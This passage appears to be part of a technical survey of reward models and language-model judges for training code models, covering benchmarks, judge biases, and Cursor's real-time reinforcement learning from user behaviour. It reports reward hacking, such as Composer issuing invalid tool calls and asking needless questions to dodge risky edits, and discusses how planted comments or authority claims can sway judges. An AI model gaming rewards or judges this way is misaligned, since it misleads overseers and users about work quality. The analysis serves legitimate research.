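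A further 37% of the benchmark comes from RunBugRun, ECCO and Pie4Perf, three collections whose training portions Themis also used. This is normal practice, but it means about three quarters of the test pairs closely resemble part of the training data. The overall accuracy of 91.8% is therefore probably higher than Themis would achieve on code from other sources.

### What each part of the training added

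Paul and colleagues trained several variants of the 8B model to see which parts of the method mattered. All the main models had trained on about 110,000 general pairs, including answers from Stack Exchange, before training on the code pairs. Removing the two extra loss terms lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%, and removing the general training as well lowered it to 85.1%.

The prompts helped about as much. A model trained without them scored 87.9%, and the full model scored 88.2% when its prompt listed all five qualities instead of only the relevant one. Even the model trained without prompts beat Athene by almost seven points, so most of Themis's lead must come from something else, probably its training pairs.

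The researchers also trained a separate model on each quality:

| Trained on | Correctness (%) | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
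| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |

None of these models matched the full one, even on the quality it was trained for. The readability-only model scored 15 points below the full model on readability. Paul and colleagues conclude that learning one quality helps with the others. But the single-quality models were also trained on fewer pairs, which could explain some or all of the gap.

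Variety does seem to matter, though. Training on 50,000 pairs from all eight programming languages gave an overall accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 78.6% for 50,000 pairs in Python alone. Merging the five single-quality models into one gave only 77.1%, probably because their scores were on different scales.

### Long lists and disguised mistakes

During reinforcement learning, a reward model has to rank many programs written by the same policy, and some of those programs may look better than they are. Paul and colleagues tested for both difficulties.

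For the first, they collected 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems, ran them against tests, and checked how often a reward model ranked a fully correct solution in its top ten. Themis-RM-32B did so 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the programming language. Athene, the best existing model on pairs, did so only 25% to 29% of the time. If only one of the 40 solutions were correct, ten picked at random would include it 25% of the time, so Athene's scores were practically useless here.

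The second test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks that fool automated judges. Themis-RM-32B chose the correct program 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 52% to 54% for Athene. The smallest Themis model scored close to chance, despite scoring 79.3% on the main benchmark. Even the largest model got almost one pair in five wrong, which matters because reinforcement learning tends to exploit such mistakes.

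Both tests measured only correctness. A comment falsely claiming that a function checks its input for attacks might raise the function's security score, but Paul and colleagues didn't test this. They describe Themis as a viable source of rewards for training code models, but they didn't train a policy with it.

### Training a policy on a learned score

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did train policies on a learned score in *CODESCALER*, though only for correctness. They first trained an 8B policy with GRPO on 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests and saved the programs it wrote. Programs that passed every test became chosen answers, and the rest became rejected answers. They also matched programs with the wrong problems and labelled these as rejected, so that a policy couldn't earn a high score with good but irrelevant code. They then retrained Skywork, a general reward model,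 on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

The resulting model, CodeScaler, then replaced the tests as the reward for a fresh policy. This creates a risk that tests don't have, because a reward model may give a high score to code that doesn't even parse. The software therefore checks that each reply contains one block of valid code, and gives a reward of 0 if it doesn't. If the code is valid and its raw score is z, the reward is

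ln(1 + e^z)

This is always above zero. A valid program with a raw score of −2 gets 0.13, so even a poor but valid program gets a higher reward than a broken one.

The 8B policy trained on CodeScaler's score solved an average of 38.6% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on the tests. With 14B policies, the averages were 43.4% and 39.1%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the learned score's finer gradations, which can distinguish between two programs that both pass or both fail.

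The model was trained on test results but did better than the tests themselves, possibly because it had already learned from many attempts at the same problems. But it also did better than tests on two other problem sets, by 0.6 to 2.2 points on average. Those sets had machine-written tests, which are less reliable and so easier to outperform.

The paper also reports a gain of 14.6 points over the starting 8B model "without requiring any test cases", after training on 44,000 problems, 20,000 of them new and without tests. The original 24,000 problems had already given a gain of 13.6 points, so the new ones added only one point. CodeScaler also learned from labels produced by tests, so the method reuses information from tests more than it removes the need for them.

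### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Several reward models appear in both the CodeScaler and Themis papers, so we can compare their accuracy with their usefulness in training. The table combines both papers' results. The fourth column shows how well each model picked the best of eight solutions, and the last shows the average score of an 8B policy trained with it.

| Reward model | Themis benchmark, correctness (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Best of eight (%) | Policy trained with it (%) |
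|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 87.3 | 81.5 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 72.2 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 80.9 | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 85.6 | 82.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

Among the three CodeScaler models, the more accurate ones also yielded better policies. This relationship does not hold across model families. Skywork-8B and CodeScaler-8B have almost the same accuracy on the Themis correctness pairs, but the policies trained with them are nine points apart. CodeScaler-1.7B was the worst at picking the best of eight solutions, yet training with it produced a better policy than training with Skywork or AceCodeRM.

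Part of the difference comes from the safeguards. When Zhu and colleagues gave Skywork the same code check and reward formula, its policy's average rose from 29.3% to 32.0%. The remaining 6.6-point gap must come from CodeScaler's extra training, which included thousands of mistakes made by a policy like the one it would train. Benchmark pairs mostly contain mistakes from other sources. A developer choosing a reward model should therefore test it on programs from the policy it will train, and preferably run a short training experiment too.

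### Telling bad answers apart

GRPO uses the score of every answer in the group, so a reward model has to do more than pick the best one. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) measured how well reward models and model-written tests rank both right and wrong answers. They took 542 short Python problems from two existing benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each problem they chose five solutions, one correct and four that failed different shares of the tests. They then ranked the solutions using either a reward model's scores or the results of about ten tests written by a language model.

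Each cell below gives the result on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+. Guessing would get 20%.

| Method | Best solution ranked first (%) | Worst ranked last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 / 74.9 | 53.5 / 39.2 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2 / 75.1 | 59.2 / 46.0 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 / 68.5 | 80.7 / 73.9 |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2 / 79.9 | 84.0 / 80.1 |

AceCodeRM found the best solution about as reliably as tests written by a language model of the same size, but it was much less reliable at finding the worst one. All these models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

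Ficek and colleagues point out that ranking wrong solutions is partly subjective. The broken `mean` function fails nearly every test, but one small edit would fix it. It may be reasonable for a reward model to score it above a muddled program that passes more tests.

When every program in a group fails during GRPO training, a learned score still ranks them, so GRPO pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring failure. This is useful if the score reflects how close a program is to working, but harmful if it reflects tidy formatting.

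The same problem appears when a reward model scores an agent's whole session in a repository, including its searches, edits and test runs. *SWE-RM* (2025) found that two such reward models could be almost equally good at picking the best session and still give very different results in reinforcement learning. It found that the results also depend on how well the model separates successful sessions from failed ones across different tasks, and on how well its scores are calibrated. If they are calibrated, about 80% of the sessions scored at 0.8 succeed. Bradley-Terry training guarantees neither property, because it only compares answers to the same request.

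Their own reward model did well on both. Using it to choose among several attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Flash raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0%.

### Explanations and other answers without a known best

None of Themis's five qualities covers an explanation. The readability prompt mentions comments and documentation, but only as part of good code. If the developer passes only the code to Themis, Reply A and Reply D get the same score under all five prompts, although D's explanation is false. Themis was first trained on general pairs that included written answers, so it might score the two replies differently if given the whole of each. Paul and colleagues' code benchmark doesn't test this.

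A developer could add a sixth prompt for explanations, but would have to find the pairs for it somewhere other than in merged commits.

The best training method for such pairs may also differ from the best one for pairs about correctness. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) compared supervised training, in which a model imitates the preferred answers, with supervised training followed by DPO. Across six kinds of code preference, supervised training alone worked well when the task had an objectively verifiable best answer. When it didn't, adding DPO helped the model find better answers than the training examples.

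This makes sense, because a model that copies a perfect answer has nothing more to learn from a worse one. If the preferred answer is only the better of two mediocre explanations, a model that copies it also learns its faults. DPO uses the comparison to push the model away from the worse explanation, which can make the model's explanations better than the preferred one. But the direction of that push depends on the label, and for explanations the label has to come from a person or a language model that can tell which one is true.

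## Language models as judges of code: order, labels and taste

Developers who need more labels than people can supply often get them from a language model. GPT-4 selected the acceptable feedback for DPO-F+'s training pairs, and several language models selected the commits used to train Themis. A judge can also score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Either way, the judge's mistakes become part of what the policy learns.

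Random errors in a judge's labels do less harm than a consistent bias. If a judge picks the better answer 57% of the time and errs at random, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to enough of its labels will still score the better answer 0.28 higher, a weak signal in the right direction. But if the judge consistently favours confident answers, more labels won't correct that bias.

### Picking the correct program

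Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, measured how often language models can pick correct code without running it. They collected attempts at 1,055 contest problems from strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the attempts with each problem's tests. They then randomly paired correct attempts with incorrect ones to make 5,352 pairs.

The pairs cover three tasks. For code generation, the judge compares two programs for the same problem. For repair, it compares two attempted fixes, given the faulty program and its error message. For test writing, it compares two test cases, each with an input and the output a model predicted, and only one of those outputs is right. The judge writes its own solution first and then chooses, with no ties allowed. It sees each pair in both orders, and the scores below are averages over the two.

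| Judge | Generation (%) | Repair (%) | Test writing (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |

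The top four are reasoning models. Even Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model that Meta trained specifically to judge. Training a model to judge can make it worse at judging code. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained further as a judge, averaged 62.6%, compared with 67.7% for the model it started from. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data for training judges contains too little code.

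AceCodeRM-32B had picked the correct program in 73.7% of the Themis pairs, so these pairs are harder. The wrong programs came from better programmers and contain subtler mistakes, which matters for training because a policy's remaining mistakes also tend to get subtler as it improves. In another test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.9% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs, but only 42.5% of the time for its own. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse on Gemini's programs, dropping from 73.5% to 44.3%, so Gemini's low score probably isn't due to overlooking its own errors.

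All these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and a current model would probably score higher.

### When the answers change places

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better on generation when the correct program came first, but better on repair when it came second, so one standard correction can't fix the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

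Randomizing the order of the answers turns this bias into noise. But if a developer compares each new version of a policy with the old one and always puts the new answer second, a judge that favors the second answer, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, will rate the new version higher even if the policy hasn't changed.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much of a reply the judge should see. Across 12 judges, average accuracy on generation was 70.3% with the code and its comments, 69.3% without the comments, and 71.4% with the whole reply, including any text around the code. They recommend showing the judge the whole reply. But the differences are small, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did slightly worse with the whole reply (80.6%) than with only the code and comments (82.0%). The replies also came from models that hadn't been trained on the judge's score, and a policy trained on that score might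 learn to add reassuring comments.

### A note about the first answer

Claims that judges cannot check can still sway them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added a short note about each answer in the CodeJudgeBench pairs to the judge's prompt, without changing the code. In the authority version, the notes said that the first answer followed a standard expert handbook and that the second was "non-canonical". Other notes said that the first answer came from a well-known model, that someone had refined it, that its tone was confident, or that it was long and detailed.

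These claims were always about the first answer, which was the correct one in half of the comparisons. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, judged repairs. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Claim about the first answer | Right when correct answer is first (%) | Right when correct answer is second (%) | Average (%) | Chose first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
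| None | 67.4 | 49.3 | 58.3 | 59 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 82.8 | 26.5 | 54.6 | 78 |
| Comes from a well-known model | 72.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 65 |
| Refined version | 87.7 | 20.0 | 53.8 | 84 |
| Confident tone | 93.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 90 |
| Long and detailed | 51.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 45 |

In the expert handbook row, the judge chose the correct repair 82.8% of the time when it came first. When it came second, the judge chose it only 26.5% of the time and chose the wrong first answer the other 73.5%. Overall, the judge chose the first answer 78% of the time, up from 59% without the note. Being correct raised a first answer's chance of being chosen by 17 percentage points without the note but only 9 with it.

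Average accuracy fell by less than four points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss most of this. One who always put the correct answer first would conclude that the note had improved the judge by 15 points.

That makes Zhao and colleagues' results for a stronger judge hard to interpret. They tested this judge, a GPT model whose version they don't name, only with the correct answer first. Without notes, it scored 80.0% on generation, 82.9% on repair and 77.5% on test writing, close to the best judges of 2025. Its repair score rose to 92.5% when a note called the first answer refined, but it may just have become more likely to choose whichever answer came first. Its test-writing score fell to 62.5% when a note attributed the correct answer to a well-known model, although trust in the name should have raised it. The notes clearly affected its verdicts, but this design can't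 show whether they made it a worse judge overall.

The claim about length made the 3B judge less likely to prefer the answer the claim described. The answers themselves didn't get longer, so this doesn't show that judges dislike long answers.

A note saying that someone revised an answer to make it correct would be good evidence for that answer if the note were true. But the judge can't check this, and a policy could learn to make the same claim in a comment. The claim may have less effect in a comment than in the judge's own instructions, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

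They ran each comparison twice to see whether the judge repeated its verdict. On repairs, the 3B judge did so 65.8% of the time without a note and 87.1% of the time with the note about a confident tone. Repeated verdicts became more common as average accuracy fell, so they were not a reliable sign of quality here.

Another small judge, Qwen3-4B, gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs, and its reported accuracy covers only those pairs. On many of the others, it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

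### Predicting what working developers choose

Every CodeJudgeBench pair has a correct answer, but programmers also choose between answers that both work. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 judges with developers' choices between two completions in an editor, two requested edits, or two chat replies.

Each language model judged every pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer on 68.1% of the completions for which its verdict stayed the same, but on only 55.6% when changed verdicts counted as mistakes. On chat replies, Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.8% and 27.8% by these two measures, so its verdict stayed the same on only about 42% of the pairs. Even with changed verdicts excluded, the best judges scored only 68% on completions, 56% on edits and 67% on chat.

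The study also included two small reward models, whose scores don't depend on the order of the answers. Their scores matched developers' preferences on 51% and 61% of completions and on fewer than half of the edits. Removing order bias is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to make a model's scores reliably match those preferences.

Other people couldn't fully predict these choices either. Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 pairs from each setting. Their majority vote matched the original developer's choice on 25 of the completion pairs, 20 of the edit pairs and 21 of the chat pairs. The samples are small, but they suggest that some choices depended on the developer's taste or on project knowledge that the annotators lacked.

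Mittal and colleagues had a language model mark which answer in each pair was stronger on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then fitted statistical models to estimate how much each quality mattered to developers and to the judges. In chat, developers preferred shorter explanations of code, while judges preferred longer ones. A policy trained on these judges' verdicts would probably learn to write longer explanations than its users want.

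### How far experts disagree about style

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied taste more directly. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into functions), computational complexity or readability. In each pair that differed in commenting or modularity, a model wrote one snippet. People wrote all the others. In total, 73 experts took part, with three rating each pair from 0 (strong preference for the first snippet) to 5 (strong preference for the second).

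Before comparing models with these experts, Mokhova and colleagues checked whether the models' own preferences were coherent. They asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then, in a new session, between two snippets that fit those descriptions. The consistency score is the share of cases where the two choices match. They also reversed the order of the options, and the swap score is the share of cases where the model still chose the same content.

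Qwen3-8B had a consistency score of 0.90 but a swap score of 0.00. Whenever the options changed places, it chose the same letter, and therefore the other option. A program that always answers "A" would score 1.00 on consistency and 0.00 on swap. Qwen3-8B's consistency therefore came from position and doesn't show that it had any preference about code.

gpt-5-mini, which the paper calls GPT-5, had a swap score of 0.63 but a consistency score of only 0.25. Random choices would match its stated preference about half the time, so the model systematically chose against it. Mokhova and colleagues treat this as a failure, but a person might also like extensive comments in general and find them excessive in a ten-line function. The researchers had checked that the experts could tell which snippet had more comments, but not whether the experts' choices matched their stated preferences.

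Mokhova and colleagues don't report an agreement coefficient for the experts because they don't think these questions have a correct answer. They report that two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 on commenting. Two people who picked from the six ratings at random would differ by 1.94. The true chance level depends on how often the experts used each rating, but there was clearly little consensus about comments.

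The paper measures the models against the average of the three expert ratings, so the models' figures aren't comparable with the experts' 1.74. Suppose three experts rate a pair 0, 1 and 5. They differ from one another by 3.33 on average, but a model that answers 2 matches their average and gets a perfect score, even though it is 3 points away from the expert who answered 5.

### Errors of fact and differences of taste

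A judge that prefers a broken program has made a factual error. A stronger judge might avoid this error, and running the code can expose it, as shown by the judges that saw program output on BigCodeArena. But if two developers want different amounts of commenting, a stronger judge can't decide who is right.

Many comparisons involve both measurable facts and taste. In one complexity pair, gpt-5-mini strongly preferred a bubble sort, a simple but usually slow method, to a merge sort, on the grounds that this merge sort wasted time copying lists. Mokhova and colleagues cite the answer as an example of brittle reasoning, but the complaint about copying may be correct, and two of the three experts also preferred the bubble sort. Timing both programs would show which is faster on long lists, but a developer who sorts ten items would still have to judge whether the difference matters.

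More labels don't settle a difference of taste, and training can make a model produce almost every time what only a modest majority prefers. Suppose two thirds of developers prefer the version of a function with more comments. Bradley-Terry then scores that version 0.69 higher. Under the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing that version by e^(0.69/β). If β is 0.1 and both versions were equally likely at the start, the policy will write the heavily commented version about 1,000 times as often, so the third of developers who prefer the other version will almost never see it.

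### Which remedies help with which problem

Judging every pair in both orders requires twice as many judgments but reveals verdicts that depend on position. It doesn't reveal when a false claim inside an answer sways the judge, because the claim moves with the answer. If code includes a false comment about following official guidelines, the judge may choose that code in both orders, and the verdict will look reliable. Developers can at least remove labels they control. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, hid model names from its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it score each completion separately. The judge's scores correlated at 0.81 with people's average scores on 450 completions, but differed greatly from them on 11% of the completions.

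Scoring answers separately removes order effects but produces many ties. On CodeJudgeBench's generation pairs, QwQ-32B gave both programs the same score 46.6% of the time, ranked them correctly 46.1% of the time and wrongly 7.3%. Jiang and colleagues see these ties as a reason to compare answers directly. For training labels, though, a tie can be better than a guess. When QwQ gave different scores, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 77% when it had to choose a winner for every pair. The tied pairs were probably harder, so discarding them would leave the reward model with fewer examples of subtle bugs.

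A developer can also train on ties. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie can be

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when d is zero, so training moves the scores together. The loss is exactly the same whether nobody sees a difference or the developers split evenly, with half strongly preferring each version, so each person's vote is worth keeping.

Naming the criterion helps when the judge might otherwise weigh the wrong quality, as Themis showed, but it helps less with matters of taste. The experts knew they were comparing commenting and still disagreed, because the criterion doesn't specify how many comments are too many. Someone has to choose a direction, such as "prefer fewer comments", and include it in the instruction. Even then, the judge may consider other qualities, as gpt-5-mini did when it brought readability and comments into its verdicts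 on complexity.

The remaining option is to model each developer's preferences. A reward could add a personal score for style to a shared score for quality, and count the personal score only when the code passes its tests, as ReCode does with its reasoning score. Mokhova and colleagues suggest using their data for assistants that follow personal preferences, but they didn't build one. Each expert rated about 89 or 176 pairs, roughly 22 to 44 for each of the four qualities. That might be enough to estimate a few simple preferences.

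A profile of the developer may not be enough, though. Mokhova and colleagues also surveyed 25 software engineers, who said their choices on all four qualities depended on the project's requirements. The same person may want thorough comments in a library that others will maintain but none in a script they will soon delete.

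## Learning from what developers do with the code: Cursor's Composer

A developer who deletes an assistant's comments from a throwaway script but keeps them in a shared library has shown a preference in each case without rating anything. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on this kind of behaviour, and in March 2026 it described how it does this for its coding agent, Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

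### A simpler case: autocomplete

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

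0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The training mostly removed suggestions that people would have rejected. That makes the tool less distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

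### The five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their loop uses real people instead:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of Composer and turns users' responses into rewards.
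2. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version through its own tests to look for regressions. These include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real sessions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning uses a policy's own answers to estimate how to improve it. After an update, old sessions come from a model that Cursor no longer uses. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

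But a short feedback loop limits what the reward can measure. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If the edit causes a failure a month later, Cursor will already have trained on it.

### What kept edits and complaints can show

Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward formula, but it does report two relevant behaviours: whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

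In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor measures developers' responses to its agent's work when it tests the software around its models. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the agent succeeded. Moving on to another feature suggests success, while pasting in a stack trace (the error report from a crash) suggests failure.

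These signals would probably catch Reply C, because it left the `mean` function broken and the user would complain again. But Reply D, which gives the right correction with a false explanation, would look just like Reply A, because in both cases the user would keep the edit and move on.

For debugging, a follow-up can be very informative because the developer has often run the program. Keep Rate is harder to interpret. An agent may add print statements to locate a bug, and the developer should delete them afterwards, so useful code gets a low score. A patch that only hides a crash may stay for months and so get a high score.

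An explanation leaves no code edit to track. In *SWE-chat*, developers wrote all the committed code themselves in 25% of sessions and used the agent for other help. Their follow-up messages could still serve as a signal, but a second question may come from confusion or from interest, and a developer who believes a false explanation may ask nothing more.

### The reported improvement

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

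Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, and doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. For scale, Claude Code users in *SWE-chat* pushed back after 45.7% of prompts. A relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to 44.3%, which is a small change for one user but worthwhile across millions of requests.

The training also partly optimizes the first two figures. They show that Cursor can change how users respond, but not that the code has fewer bugs. The A/B test does at least control for differences between users. Without it, a change in who uses the product could easily hide a 2% improvement, because according to Cursor, acceptance of agents' code rises by about 6% relative to the average with each standard deviation of a user's experience.

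### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for them and learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

Suppose a kept edit gets a reward of 1 and a rejected edit gets −1. On a task where users keep 80% of edits, an attempt gets 0.6 on average. On a task where they keep 30%, it gets −0.4. Discarding examples with broken tool calls amounts to giving them a reward of 0, so on the harder task the model gets a higher average reward from a broken call than from an attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, an attempt has the higher average reward on both tasks.

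In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A reward of 0 for showing nothing makes sense for Tab, because someone who is typing hasn't asked for help. But when someone asks Composer for a fix, an unnecessary question wastes their time.

Cursor couldn't penalize every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Agents may also ask too rarely. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Composer's reward went wrong because the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the formula but don't explain the quirk.

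A reward that compared each edit with the average edit could have this effect. Suppose users keep 90%, 70% and 50% of three equally common kinds of edit. The average is 70%, so training discourages the 50% kind, and Composer asks questions instead. The average of the remaining edits is now 80%, so the next round of training discourages the 70% kind too.

Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize it, though it hasn't said how.

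Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go undetected when real people are trying to get work done, because each attempt becomes, in effect, a bug report. This seems right for failures that users notice. But users may neither complain about a security hole nor delete the code that contains it, and then they offer no more protection than the easy tests in the APPS experiment.

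*SWE-chat* provides some evidence of this problem. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived into commits, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Yet an automatic analyser flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the mostly agent-written commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. The tasks may have differed, and not every warning is a real vulnerability. Still, rewarding survival alone would favour the mostly agent-written sessions, which had more warnings, perhaps because developers checked that code less carefully.

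### Augment's record of text changes

Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes an earlier method for code completion. Augment wanted to avoid preference pairs because a hired annotator might need a day to understand a large codebase before labelling one example, and asking working developers to choose between two suggestions would interrupt them.

Augment regularly records the state of the project and the editor, along with each change to the text. This captures half-written functions and broken code, which developers rarely publish. Augment trains a reward model on these records, and says it can use 100 times as much data as it could with valid comparison pairs. The data came from its own developers and from people who had opted in, not from customers' private code.

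Augment claims that the method helped as much as doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data. In the caption to its chart, it makes a more modest comparison, to doubling the training data. The accuracy figures come from an internal benchmark. Augment doesn't explain which text changes count for or against a suggestion, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward measures usefulness or just similarity to what the developer typed next.

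### A public test of code survival

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give much more detail in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They collected 151,837 pieces of work from real use of the coding agent OpenHands, each running from a user's request to the agent's statement that it had finished. They trained a critic, a reward model for agents' sessions, to predict either whether the project merged the resulting change or code survival, the share of the agent's committed lines that remained in the final merged version.

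Only 6% of the pieces of work had a merge label, and 4% had a survival label. Work without an identifiable commit got no survival label, so pure explanations had none. To learn from the rest, the researchers had a language model mark 24 features in every piece, such as insufficient testing or a user's request to undo a change. The critic learned to predict these features along with the outcome.

Accuracy here is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merging. The best critic trained on real sessions reached 0.69 for survival. Unit-test results seem to be a poor guide to what developers keep, although the benchmark critics also had far fewer examples and no user follow-ups to learn from.

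Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training label than merging, which reached only 0.58 in the same setup. But without the 24 features, the two labels scored almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. Two other ways of combining survival with the features gave 0.51 and 0.54, so survival's advantage depends heavily on how the model is trained.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a coding model on equal amounts of work chosen in three ways, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The original model solved 46.6%. The model solved 46.2% after training on random work, 47.8% after training on work the critic scored highly, and 50.4% after training on work whose code had fully survived. Survival evidently helped pick good examples to imitate. They didn't use survival or the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit either one.

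### Whether developers accept what helps them

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' behaviour with their speed. In the study, 243 people, mostly students, worked on short tasks for 35 minutes, with help from one of seven language models or none. Those without help averaged 400 seconds per task. The times in the table combine autocomplete and chat users, while the acceptance rates are for autocomplete only.

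| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% |

People accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, although its users worked faster than those with the 7b model. The difference in acceptance between these two models could be due to chance, and so could the time saved by 34b users compared with people who had no help. In chat alone, however, 34b users were 22.8% faster than 7b users (95% interval: 2.8% to 38.7%), even though they didn't copy code from their model any more often than 7b users did.

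Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b lasted longer than those from the 7b model, so persistence fits the speed results better than acceptance does. This supports Cursor's decision to look at persistence, though it covers only three models and the first minute after acceptance.

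In real work, other factors also influence developers' choices. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed developers two completions from different models in their own editors and counted the one they accepted as the winner. It collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who took a median of seven seconds to choose, which is hardly enough time to test the code. The resulting ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.62 with votes on coding answers in Chatbot Arena, but no more than 0.10 with any of three test-based benchmarks.

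The longer users waited, the less likely they were to accept either completion. Complaints and latency both fell in the same test of Composer, so shorter waits may explain some of its improvement.

### Expected speed and measured speed

Developers can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

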